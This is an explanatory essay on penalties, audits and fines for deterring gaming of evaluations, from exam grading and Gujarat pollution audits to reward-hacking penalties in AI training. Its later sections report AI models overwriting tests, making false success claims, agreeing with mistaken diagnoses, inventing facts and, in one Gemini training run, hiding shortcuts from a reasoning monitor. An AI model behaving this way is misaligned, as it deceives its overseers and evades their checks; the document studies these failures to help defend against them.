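The most prominent current example is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis with 6,000 questions on 42 topics such as law and medicine. Its index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so c = 1 and the threshold is 50%. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not get right.

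At launch, the index ranked models differently than accuracy did. GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index, 4.8, with 36% accuracy. GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of the questions wrongly and had an index of roughly −10.

The difference at the top has since narrowed. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed GPT-6 Astra first on the index with 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, which had the highest accuracy at 67%. On the December page for a revised question set, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads on both measures, with 67 on the index and 79% accuracy.

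Those two figures imply that Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right, so its lead comes mainly from higher accuracy. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. A model with that rate would need an accuracy of about 68% to match Fable 5.2's net score. If the same answers were scored with a penalty of 3, it would need only 49%, and with a penalty of 9, only 5%. The size of the penalty therefore strongly affects which model wins, although a model told that each mistake loses 9 points might answer fewer questions.

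AA-Omniscience does not give models the threshold. Its prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and says that abstaining is better than being wrong. A model that takes "confident" to mean 90% sure will skip many questions where answering would raise its expected score. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that answer questions from a collection of documents, and it tells them nothing about scoring. It then applies a penalty of 4, equivalent to a threshold of 80%. It aims to measure how cautious a product is as sold, and stating the rule would defeat that aim. To test whether a model can adjust its caution, an evaluator has to state the rule.

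Other benchmarks penalise errors without subtracting points. In Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, a document that meets every grading criterion but contains a material hallucination gets no credit.

### Too many blanks, and answers that are partly right

An agent can avoid a negative score by answering nothing. When AA-Omniscience launched, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this but say that abstaining on everything is rare in practice, since the most cautious model they tested still attempted 42% of the questions and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

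This kind of gaming may be less rare when people compete directly for the score. In *Suggestion*, a post on the AIcrowd competition forum, an entrant complained that everyone was frequently answering "I don't know" to keep their score above zero. According to the post, systems that attempted partly correct answers scored below zero and never reached the human reviewers, who might have preferred them. This is one competitor's account, and answering "I don't know" is not always gaming. If a wrong answer really is as bad as a right answer is good, a system that is usually wrong should abstain. Abstaining becomes gaming when the evaluator would have preferred an attempt, and here the automatic score may have penalized partly correct answers more than the human reviewers would have.

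The hallucination rate is even easier to lower this way, because a model that never answers has a rate of zero. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on AA-Omniscience, at 1%.

Kalai and colleagues propose testing at several penalties, which makes never answering less attractive if one of the penalties is zero. A model that never answers scores nothing on that part of the test, where any knowledge earns points. Moon recommends that evaluators report how often a model abstains, which questions it answers, and whether its decisions respond to the threshold. These figures would help identify a model that leaves the same questions blank whatever the penalty.

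Partly correct answers need a different fix. On AA-Omniscience, a model that answers "25" when the correct value is 24.8 scores zero, the same as if it had left the question blank. It avoids the deduction for a wrong answer but has no incentive to give a partly correct one. Partial credit would create that incentive, but the evaluator would then have to decide how many points to give for each level of detail. If "sometime in autumn" scores nearly as high as an exact date, vague answers become the safe choice.

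Some exam designers have tried to reward partial knowledge through elimination testing, in which students cross out the options they believe are wrong. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* compared elimination testing with negative marking. Under elimination testing, the share of students who left at least one question blank fell by an average of 28.3%, and the average share of questions each student left blank fell by 5.3%, but average grades did not rise. *Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias* also found less anxiety among students, which suggests that some of the harm attributed to negative marking comes from forcing students to make an all-or-nothing choice.

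## Audits and fines

A deduction for wrong answers works because the evaluator sees every mistake. Gaming is usually hidden, so the evaluator can punish only what an audit finds. The less often audits catch gaming, the larger the punishment must be to deter it, and the more it hurts anyone wrongly accused.

### How large a fine must be

Suppose gaming earns an agent G if nobody notices. With probability s, an audit detects it, and the evaluator takes back the gain and imposes a fine of F. On average, gaming earns

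(1 − s)G − sF

Gaming does not pay when this is zero or less, which means

F ≥ G(1 − s)/s

| Detection probability s | Smallest fine that deters gaming |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11G |
| 50% | G |
| 20% | 4G |
| 5% | 19G |
| 1% | 99G |

This is the same calculation as deciding whether to guess in an exam with negative marking. The agent wins its gamble with probability 1 − s, and the fine corresponds to the deduction for a wrong answer. If the evaluator cannot take back the gain, the fine has to be G/s, which is G more than if it can. That doubles the fine when s is 50% but adds only about 1% when s is 1%.

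A 1% chance of losing 99G deters gaming as well as a 50% chance of losing G, but only if the agent knows the odds and cares about nothing except its average payoff. For such an agent, the table seems to support rare audits with very large fines, because audits cost money and threatening a larger fine costs almost nothing. An agent who believes that nobody ever checks will ignore a fine of any size.

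### False accusations

The audits in Chan's model of self-influencing forecasts never accuse an honest expert. Real audits sometimes do. If an honest agent faces a false accusation with probability f, honesty costs it fF on average, and gaming has to be worse than that:

(1 − s)G − sF ≤ −fF

Rearranging gives

F(s − f) ≥ G(1 − s)

The fine therefore deters gaming only to the extent that the rate at which audits catch gaming (s) exceeds the rate at which they accuse honest agents (f). If the two rates are equal, no fine deters anyone, because an agent can't reduce its chance of paying by behaving well.

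With G = 1, s = 0.5 and f = 0.1, the fine must be at least 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, compared with 1 if there were no false accusations. An honest agent then loses 0.125 on average, and will leave if taking part in the scheme is worth less than that.

An evaluator can often reduce false accusations by demanding stronger evidence, though it then catches less gaming. Suppose this lowers s to 0.3 and f to 0.01. The smallest effective fine rises to 0.7/0.29 = 2.41, but an honest agent now loses 0.024 on average, about a fifth as much as before. With these numbers, the stricter standard is better for honest agents if the evaluator can impose the larger fine.

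Large fines become harder to defend as they deter more gaming, because a larger share of the accused are innocent. If a tenth of agents game, and an audit catches half of them (s = 0.5) but also accuses a tenth of honest agents (f = 0.1), it correctly accuses 5% of all agents and wrongly accuses 9%. In that case 64% of the accused are innocent, and the share rises to 100% if the fine deters everybody.

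### Limits on fines

A student's mark may have a floor, a firm can go bankrupt, and a leaderboard may have no sanction harsher than removing a model. Economists call a limit on what someone can lose "limited liability". When the evaluator cannot raise F any further, the audits have to improve instead. Solving the last condition for s gives

s ≥ (G + fF)/(G + F)

With G = 1 and f = 0.1, a fine limited to 4 requires audits that catch 28% of gaming, and a fine limited to 1 requires 55%. If F is zero, audits must catch all gaming. A zero fine is common in AI testing. If an evaluator merely counts a cheated task as a failure, cheating can't lower the score of a model that would have failed the task anyway.

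The evaluator can overcome the limit by giving the agent something to lose, such as future work. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) analyses this for personal AI agents, which keep a memory, an account and a set of permissions for months at a time. In one part of the model, the owner permanently stops paying bonuses once a check reveals a failure. Suppose careful work earns the agent 3 per period and cutting corners earns it 4. By Su's formula, the threat deters cutting corners if the agent values the next period at least (4 − 3)/4 = 25% as much as the present one.

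That formula assumes that an agent who cuts corners always loses its future bonuses and that a careful one never does. If the chances of losing them are instead 50% and 10% per period, the agent has to value the next period at 48% of the present one. As with fines, the threat depends on the gap between the two probabilities, and careful agents who fail through bad luck are also penalized.

Su also considers paying a bonus for each verified success. Suppose careful work costs the agent 1 and raises its chance of success by 50 percentage points. The bonus must be at least 4 if the owner checks half of all results, and at least 20 if the owner checks a tenth. The average payment per success is 2 in both cases, so checking less often would cost the owner nothing extra if bonuses had no limit. But Su assumes that an owner will not pay a bonus larger than the task is worth, so checking a tenth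 of results is not enough for a task worth 10.

### Several checks at once

An evaluator may run several checks on the same work. If check k catches a share s_k of gaming and the checks fail independently, the share that escapes them all is the product of the individual misses:

(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)…

If three checks each catch half of gaming cases, and each misses cases independently of the others, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of cases go undetected. That share rises to 50% if all three miss the same cases, because the second and third checks then catch nothing new.

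More checks also produce more false accusations. If each of the three checks wrongly flags 10% of honest agents, independently of the others, then 27.1% of honest agents are flagged at least once. The table shows how this changes the smallest effective fine when G = 1.

| Checks | Gaming caught | Honest agents accused | Smallest fine | Average cost to an honest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 10% | 1.25 | 0.125 |
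| Three, independent | 87.5% | 27.1% | 0.21 | 0.056 |
| Three that miss the same cases | 50% | 27.1% | 2.18 | 0.59 |

With independent checks, honest agents are accused more often but lose less overall, because the evaluator can lower the fine. If the evaluator adds checks but keeps the fine at 1.25, honest agents' average loss rises to 0.34. The last row shows the worst outcome, because the extra checks catch no more gaming but still produce false alarms. Something similar could happen if an evaluator uses three AI judges that all overrate confident prose but otherwise make unrelated mistakes.

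Su recommends using checks with different weaknesses and reporting the results of each separately. A model can falsify its own account of what it did, and a program may pass an automated test only because the test is too narrow. Su acknowledges that the checks are not independent if the agent can influence which one it faces. The paper also recommends choosing at random which claims to check, because it considers predictable audits equivalent to none. This slightly overstates the problem, since a predictable audit still protects the work it covers, but an agent that knows which fifth of its claims the evaluator will check can safely game the rest.

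Su defines the gaming rate as the share of claimed successes that are false, and states a theorem that this rate cannot exceed the product of the checks' miss rates. The proof shows only that the share of claims that are both false and undetected cannot exceed that product. Suppose an agent claims success 100 times, 90 of them falsely, and faces three independent checks that each catch half of the false claims. On average, about 79 of the false claims fail a check and 11 get through. Eleven is within the limit of 12.5 per 100 claims, but the gaming rate by Su's definition is 90%. Even among the 21 or so claims that pass all three checks, more than half are false.

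The theorem assumes that the penalty at least cancels the gain from a detected false claim, but cancelling the gain isn't always enough to deter the attempt. If a detected claim earns nothing, an agent with a 12.5% chance of escaping detection still profits on average by trying. The deterrence condition therefore also requires a fine of at least 0.125/0.875, or one seventh, of G.

Su simulated an agent working through 3,000 tasks, 20 times under each set of rules. False claims got through on 33% of tasks when nobody checked, 15% when the agent received bonuses only for verified success, and 11.5% under the full system, which also allocates computing power and permissions according to past performance. Su calls these figures gaming rates, but the paper defines that term as a share of claims, which would make the rates about 38%, 19% and 12%. The results are also weak evidence of deterrence,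 because Su programmed the agent to make false claims less often when verification was stronger.

Su also tested two real models on 60 short tasks and found almost no gaming. The models made false claims on 0% to 1.7% of tasks. Telling the models that their bonus and "continued employment" depended on success had no detectable effect on how often they succeeded. Su argues that such words are not an incentive unless they change what the model can do or what it receives. But a prompt can affect behaviour without a real penalty, as the warnings in Kouremetis's cybersecurity tests did.

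### Penalties that also deter useful behaviour

A penalty can fall on honest agents whose useful behavior looks suspicious. In federated learning, for example, hospitals that share information about how to calibrate their instruments may improve the joint model. But their updates may also become more similar, which an auditor could take as a sign of collusion.

The later version of the federated-learning paper by Kim and colleagues deals with this by defining two thresholds for the penalty strength, α. An agent's payoff is V − αD, where V is what it would earn without penalties and D is its exposure to them, meaning how much wrongdoing the evaluator can expect to detect. The lower threshold, α_min, is the smallest α that makes harmful gaming (the kind that lowers true quality) unattractive. The upper threshold, α_benign, is the largest α at which some useful form of cooperation is still worthwhile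 for participants. An evaluator would like to set α between the two.

Kim and colleagues state that α_min never exceeds α_benign, so a suitable setting always exists. This is false. Suppose harmful gaming earns an agent 10, useful cooperation earns it 1, and each raises its exposure to the penalty by 1 compared with doing neither.

| Penalty strength α | Net gain from harmful gaming | Net gain from useful cooperation |
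|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | −4 |
| 10 | 0 | −9 |

Here, cooperation stops being worthwhile once the penalty α exceeds α_benign = 1, but gaming remains worthwhile until α reaches α_min = 10. A penalty between 1 and 10 therefore ends the cooperation without stopping the gaming.

The example satisfies the paper's assumptions, which require that harmful gaming carry more exposure than some alternative and that useful cooperation exist when there is no penalty. The mistake is in the last step of the proof, which starts from a "possibly empty" range of penalties that deter gaming but not cooperation and concludes that the thresholds must be in the right order. They need not be if the range is empty. The paper also claims that α_benign is always finite. This is false when cooperation never raises suspicion, but that exception is favorable because no penalty would deter such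 cooperation.

With one kind of gaming and one kind of cooperation, each threshold is the gain divided by the extra exposure. A suitable penalty exists if

gain from gaming ÷ its exposure ≤ gain from cooperation ÷ its exposure

In the example, no change in α helps, but a better audit could. If the auditor learned to recognise legitimate sharing, and the exposure of that sharing fell from 1 to 0.05, cooperation would survive until α reached 20, and any penalty between 10 and 20 would work. Useful cooperators are in much the same position as falsely accused agents, and the evaluator again needs an audit that tells them apart from the cheats.

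Kim and colleagues also varied the penalty in a simulation in which 30% of participants gamed. Raising α fivefold, from 0.3 to 1.5, had little effect. True quality rose only from about 0.32 to 0.34, compared with 0.95 when everyone was honest, and the price of gaming fell from about 67% to 64%. Participation stayed at 63% to 64%, which they take as a sign that the penalties had not yet discouraged useful cooperation. But agents can keep participating after they stop cooperating, and the simulation did not find the penalty at which they stop doing either.

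### Choosing whom to audit

Kim and colleagues propose a greedy method for choosing whom to audit when an evaluator can't audit everyone. It starts with the agent whose audit would reduce gaming the most, then keeps adding the agent whose audit would help most given those already chosen, until the budget runs out.

Suppose there is money for two audits. An audit of hospital A would expose four gaming schemes. An audit of hospital B would expose two of those and a fifth, and an audit of hospital C would expose the other two and a sixth. The greedy method picks A and then either B or C, which exposes five schemes, while auditing B and C would expose all six.

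The greedy choice can therefore fall short of the best one. But if each additional audit helps less as the list grows, the method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the greatest reduction in gaming that the budget allows. Adding the best possible list of n audits to those already chosen would close the whole remaining gap to the best result. With diminishing returns, at least one audit on that list must close at least 1/n of the gap by itself, and the greedy method picks one at least as good. After n picks, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/n)ⁿ of the original, which is 25% for two audits and never more than 1/e, or about 37%.

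The guarantee is relative to the best use of the same budget, so it does not limit how much gaming remains. If the best two audits would reduce gaming by 10%, the two chosen by the greedy method might reduce it by as little as 7.5%. The evaluator also has to know how much each audit would help, which requires some estimate of who is gaming.

Diminishing returns is a reasonable assumption when each audit uncovers separate wrongdoing, but it can fail when agents collude. Suppose two hospitals are coordinating, and the evidence appears only when an auditor compares their records. Auditing either one alone is worth nothing, auditing both is worth 10, and auditing any other hospital is worth 1. With a budget of two audits, the greedy method picks two of the other hospitals, for a total of 2 instead of the possible 10. This is a weakness in a framework that treats collusion as a major concern.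 Agents near the bottom of a fixed ranking can also infer that they are safe from audits, so an evaluator would probably want to reserve some audits for agents chosen at random.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best field experiment on audits comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system whose rules let the regulator revoke a dishonest auditor's licence, close a polluting plant or cut off its electricity. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 for a typical textile factory, so some auditors presumably never took the pollution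 measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
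- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system reduced this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

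Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which makes sense because the regulator saved its toughest penalties for readings far above the limit. Few studies of gaming measure true quality this directly.

The reform changed both G and s in the deterrence condition. Auditors were randomly assigned and paid centrally, so they could no longer win business by being lenient, which reduced the gain from a false report. The repeat visits raised the chance of detection. With a 20% chance of a check, deterring a single false reading would require a fine of four times the gain. But an auditor who regularly reports false readings is much easier to catch. If the checks are independent, the chance that at least one of ten false readings gets a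 second measurement is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another, since repeat visits would give auditors only a weak incentive to be accurate if a reputation for leniency still brought in clients. The accuracy bonuses probably helped, but the evidence for that is not experimental. Higher pay may have mattered by giving auditors more to lose, although the extra 21,000 rupees was less than the estimated 26,000 it cost to start doing the job properly. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, which found that higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely.

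The regulator changed its rules in January 2015. According to 3ie, a non-profit that helped fund the experiment, Gujarat's auditors would be randomly assigned and their work double-checked. The experiment does not show how well those two measures work without the other two.

### Exam grading in New York and Romania

In the 2000s, high-school students in New York State generally needed to score 65 out of 100 on Regents exams in five core subjects to earn a standard Regents diploma, or 55 for a lower one. Teachers at the student's own school marked the exams. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, found suspiciously few scores just below these cutoffs in New York City and suspiciously many just above. They estimate that from 2004 to 2010, teachers inflated more than 40% of the core-subject scores that would have fallen just short, or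 about 6% of all tests.

The rules already included a form of audit, which required schools to mark maths and science papers a second time if they scored between 60 and 64. Because this check covered only narrow failures, it could correct papers wrongly failed but not those wrongly passed, and it gave teachers a chance to add the points needed to pass. In 2011 the state ordered schools to stop re-marking these papers, and manipulation fell by about 80%. In 2012 teachers from other schools began marking the papers at central sites, and the remaining manipulation disappeared.

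Neither reform relied on fines. The right fine would have been hard to calculate anyway, because most of the teachers' gain was not financial. Dee and colleagues found that school accountability systems and performance pay could not explain the pattern, and concluded that many teachers wanted to spare students the consequences of failing. An evaluator who estimated G from the teachers' bonuses would have set the fine far too low.

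When teachers inflated a student's score above a cutoff, the student's chance of graduating rose by about 17 percentage points. But the chance of taking the courses and exams for an advanced diploma fell by about 10 points, probably because students who had not mastered the basics moved on without repeating them. Ending the practice made the scores more accurate and left some students without a diploma they would otherwise have received.

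Romania had a similar experience when it installed cameras to monitor its high-school exit exam. Borcan, Lindahl and Mitrut reported in 2017 that the monitoring significantly reduced fraud but also reduced poor students' access to college, according to a summary by Dee and colleagues. If cheating had been one of the few ways these students could compete, they lost it without gaining another.

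## Penalties built into the score or the training reward

Audits cost money and miss some of the gaming. An evaluator who can measure suspicious behaviour automatically can instead subtract a penalty from every score:

adjusted score = score − α × measure of suspected gaming

A penalty built into the score or training reward might depend on the length of an answer, a model's distance from a trusted earlier version, or the output of a cheating detector. Because the penalty applies to all work, an agent can't count on going unchecked. But a high value on any of these measures is only a sign of gaming, and honest work can produce one too.

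In the one-direction model, a penalty proportional to the shift z lowers the reward for each unit of gaming from r to r − α. With r = 2 and k = 1, setting α to 1 halves the best shift and lowers M from 2 to ½, and setting it to 2 removes the incentive. An α of 3 is too large because the reward per unit becomes −1, so the agent gains ½ by shifting the other way, for instance by cutting useful detail from its answers.

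### Adjusting for length and style

AlpacaEval uses an AI judge to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and reports the model's win rate, which is how often the judge prefers its answers. The judge tends to favor longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) prompted the baseline model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, to be either concise or as detailed as possible. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed.

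Their correction starts with a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts:

log-odds of winning = model term + φ × length term + instruction term

The model term reflects how good the model is overall, and the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The length term is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by its standard deviation and passed through the hyperbolic tangent, a curve that flattens out, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. Dubois and colleagues estimate the weight φ separately for each model. They then set the length term to zero, recalculate the chance of winning on each instruction, and average the results. This estimates what the win rate would be if both models had written equally long answers.

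Suppose the model and instruction terms add up to −0.4 on one instruction, φ is 1, and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is 0.76, so the log-odds are 0.36 and the chance of winning is 59%. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.4 and the chance is 40%. φ plays the same role as α, but the evaluator estimates it from the judge's past verdicts instead of choosing it.

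| Model | Win rate, concise | Win rate, detailed | Adjusted, concise | Adjusted, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |

Across the models tested, the adjustment reduced the typical variation between prompts from 25% of a model's average win rate to 10%. But for the last two models in the table, the gap between concise and detailed answers narrowed by only two or three percentage points, and the relative variation fell mainly because their win rates rose. Either the correction removed too little, or the detailed answers really were better.

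The adjusted ranking also agreed more closely with the human votes on Chatbot Arena. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, although the rise could be due to chance (p = 0.07). If the rise is real, the AI judge probably overvalued length even more than human voters do.

Human votes can also need adjusting for style. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, asked why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low when anecdotal experience suggested otherwise. When it adjusted the votes for answer length and formatting, the ranking changed. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later noticed that newer models seemed more expressive, and in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* they also adjusted for emoji and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard that adjusts for style.

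These adjustments go wrong when length or tone is useful. A beginner who asks how to change a tyre needs a longer answer than someone who asks for the capital of France, and a regression on length can't separate the judge's reward for extra words from its reward for extra help. If half of the length effect in the example above was deserved, the right win probability would be about 50%, and the raw 59% and the adjusted 40% would be equally wrong. Arena (formerly LMArena) acknowledges a similar problem with its adjustment for tone, since cheerful answers may also tend to be better.

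*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval's regression can estimate the effect of length reliably only if each model gives some long answers and some short ones. AlpacaEval does not check this. If a model always gives long answers, the regression has to estimate how its short answers would have scored without any examples of them.

A correction can also create a new way to game the score. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters except where they were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the model's losses to brevity, and the adjustment raised its win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Shrinking φ towards zero reduced this to 12.2% and had almost no effect on models that weren't gaming the score. Even without that change, the trick would not have helped GPT-4, because every version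 on the leaderboard had an adjusted win rate of at least 30% without it. A more serious weakness is that the adjustment corrects only for length, so it did not stop the "null model" from winning most of its comparisons with one fixed response.

### Penalising distance from a trusted baseline

An evaluator who can't list every irrelevant feature can penalise unfamiliar behaviour in general. Developers have long done this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot to give answers that a reward model scores highly. The reward model only approximates people's judgments, so with enough training against it, the chatbot starts to produce nonsense that scores well.

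The usual remedy is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the chatbot and the version that training started from. For each answer, the developer takes the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, then averages this over the answers the new version gives. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. The table compares the two divergences for a chatbot that has learned to give a particular answer 10% of the time, while its other answers keep their relative frequencies.

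| Baseline's probability of the answer | KL divergence | Square root of χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.9 |
| 0.01% | 0.60 | 10 |
| 0.0001% | 1.06 | 100 |

KL rises slowly as the answer becomes stranger, so a high enough reward can still make nonsense worthwhile. The χ² penalty rises much faster.

Laidlaw and colleagues also change what the penalty compares. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the KL penalty compares the choices two policies make in the same situation. A policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin at each step is close to the baseline by this measure, but after many steps the patient's glucose may be far outside the healthy range. Their penalty instead compares how often each policy reaches a given situation and takes a given action there, which they call its occupancy measure. For a chatbot that answers a single question, the two approaches are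 equivalent.

Their theorem gives a lower bound on the gain in true reward, which is what this literature calls true quality. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the situations and actions that the baseline produces. Let P be the new policy's gain over the baseline on the proxy and T its gain in true reward, both in units of the standard deviation under the baseline. Then

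T ≥ (P − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) ÷ r

The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward, with weight r, and an unrelated remainder, with weight √(1 − r²). A policy at distance χ² can raise the remainder by at most √χ² standard deviations. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

Suppose r is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 2, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.19 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the true reward may have fallen by as much as 0.25 standard deviations.

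To use the theorem, the evaluator subtracts α√χ² from the proxy, where α is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. Staying at the baseline makes the bound zero, so a policy that maximises the bound can't be worse than the baseline. The guarantee holds only if r is positive and the evaluator knows its value, which requires judging the true reward on at least a sample of the baseline's behaviour. The new policy must also do only things that the baseline sometimes does. Since P cannot exceed √χ², a poor proxy leaves little room for improvement. When r is 0.8, the bound is positive only if P is more than 60% of √χ², and when r is 0.3, P must be more than 95% of it.

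Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on a chatbot, a simple grid game and three simulators. In the traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true reward depended on commuting time. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, which let motorway traffic flow freely while the other cars waited. The table shows the median true reward across five runs, where higher is better.

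| Task | Baseline | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Grid game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

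Both penalties prevented the collapse that occurred without a penalty, but only the occupancy penalty clearly beat the baseline in every simulator. Most of the benefit came from comparing occupancy instead of actions. In glucose control, a KL penalty on occupancy scored −48.9, nearly as good as the χ² penalty. For the chatbot, the advantage of χ² over KL was smaller than the variation between runs. The "true" reward in that test was itself a larger reward model.

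A penalty can prevent harm and still bring little improvement. In glucose control, training with the χ² penalty produced 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward did, but in the pandemic simulator it produced only 11%. Laidlaw and colleagues got these results by using the true reward to pick the best of several penalty strengths, so an evaluator who can't see the true reward might do worse.

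Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take a more pessimistic approach. They consider every reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. This leads to a new bound:

T ≥ rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

With r = 0.8, P = 1 and χ² = 2, the new bound guarantees a gain of 0.20, compared with 0.19 under the old one. Both bounds become positive at the same point, so the new one never guarantees an improvement that the old one would miss, but it is a better target for training. Liu and colleagues report higher worst-case rewards than the earlier method in five environments, which is unsurprising because their method maximises worst-case reward. They also report higher average rewards and less variation across a wide range of correlations, which is better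 evidence that the method helps. The method still offers no protection in situations the baseline never reaches, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad.

### Training against a cheating detector

A distance penalty discourages new behaviour whether it is good or bad. A detector that recognises cheating can be more selective. The developer runs it on each attempt during training and lowers the reward when it detects likely cheating.

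In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a detector that reads the internal activity of a coding model as it writes. They trained the model Qwen3-8B on programming problems with a prompt that allowed shortcuts, such as printing the expected outputs without solving the problem. The reward was 1 for passing the visible tests, minus α times the detector's score, which ranged from 0 to 1. Without the penalty, 82% to 91% of passes on new problems were cheats, compared with 1% to 5% when α was 2 or 10. The detector added a tenth of a second to training steps that took nearly two minutes. Jiang and colleagues stress that shortcuts were rare without the permissive prompt, so the experiment shows how well a penalty suppresses cheating that has already become common.

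Simple penalties worked much less well in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, November 2026). The study trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, in three settings where it learned to cheat without encouragement. It could overwrite the tests in a coding task, agree with a patient's mistaken diagnosis in a medical chat, or pad a biography with invented facts. The study used two kinds of detector, an AI judge and a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. In the coding task, the model was cheating by the end of most runs despite the penalty.

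Whether a penalty deters cheating depends on the rewards and the chance of honest success, as well as on the detector's accuracy. In one reward scheme for code, compiling earns 0.5, passing the tests earns 3 more, and being flagged as cheating loses 3. If the detector is right 90% of the time, cheating earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt with a 35% chance of success earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25, since the detector wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts. With these values, honesty earns more than cheating whenever the detector is right more than about 83% of the time.

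This works if the errors are random. Wong and colleagues simulated detectors with random errors, which did at least as well as real detectors that had been equally or more accurate before training. A real detector's errors follow patterns, and training can steer the model towards the cases the detector gets wrong. Among AI judges that scored about the same on a fixed test, the more capable ones generally performed better once training began.

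Wong and colleagues got considerably better results after they made the detectors more sensitive, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used a stronger AI judge. With these changes, the judge cut cheating by about 23 percentage points in the medical chat, without lowering performance, and by 86 points in the biographies. The probe did nearly as well in the medical chat but reduced cheating in the biographies by only 9 points. In the coding task, easier problems reduced cheating even without a detector. Every run on the hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% on the easy ones, presumably because honest work on easy problems earned a reward more often.

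The two studies are less contradictory than they look. Jiang and colleagues trained their detector on labelled examples of the same model taking shortcuts in the same kind of task, while the simple probe in the other study was trained on different data. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on examples of cheating from their own coding task, it suppressed cheating there too. A developer can collect such examples only for kinds of cheating it already knows about.

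A penalty of this kind can also teach a model to hide its cheating, because the model earns the same reward whether it lowers a detector's score by cheating less or by making its cheating harder to notice. In October, Google described a training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the penalty by reading the reasoning would have thought it worked much better than it did. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

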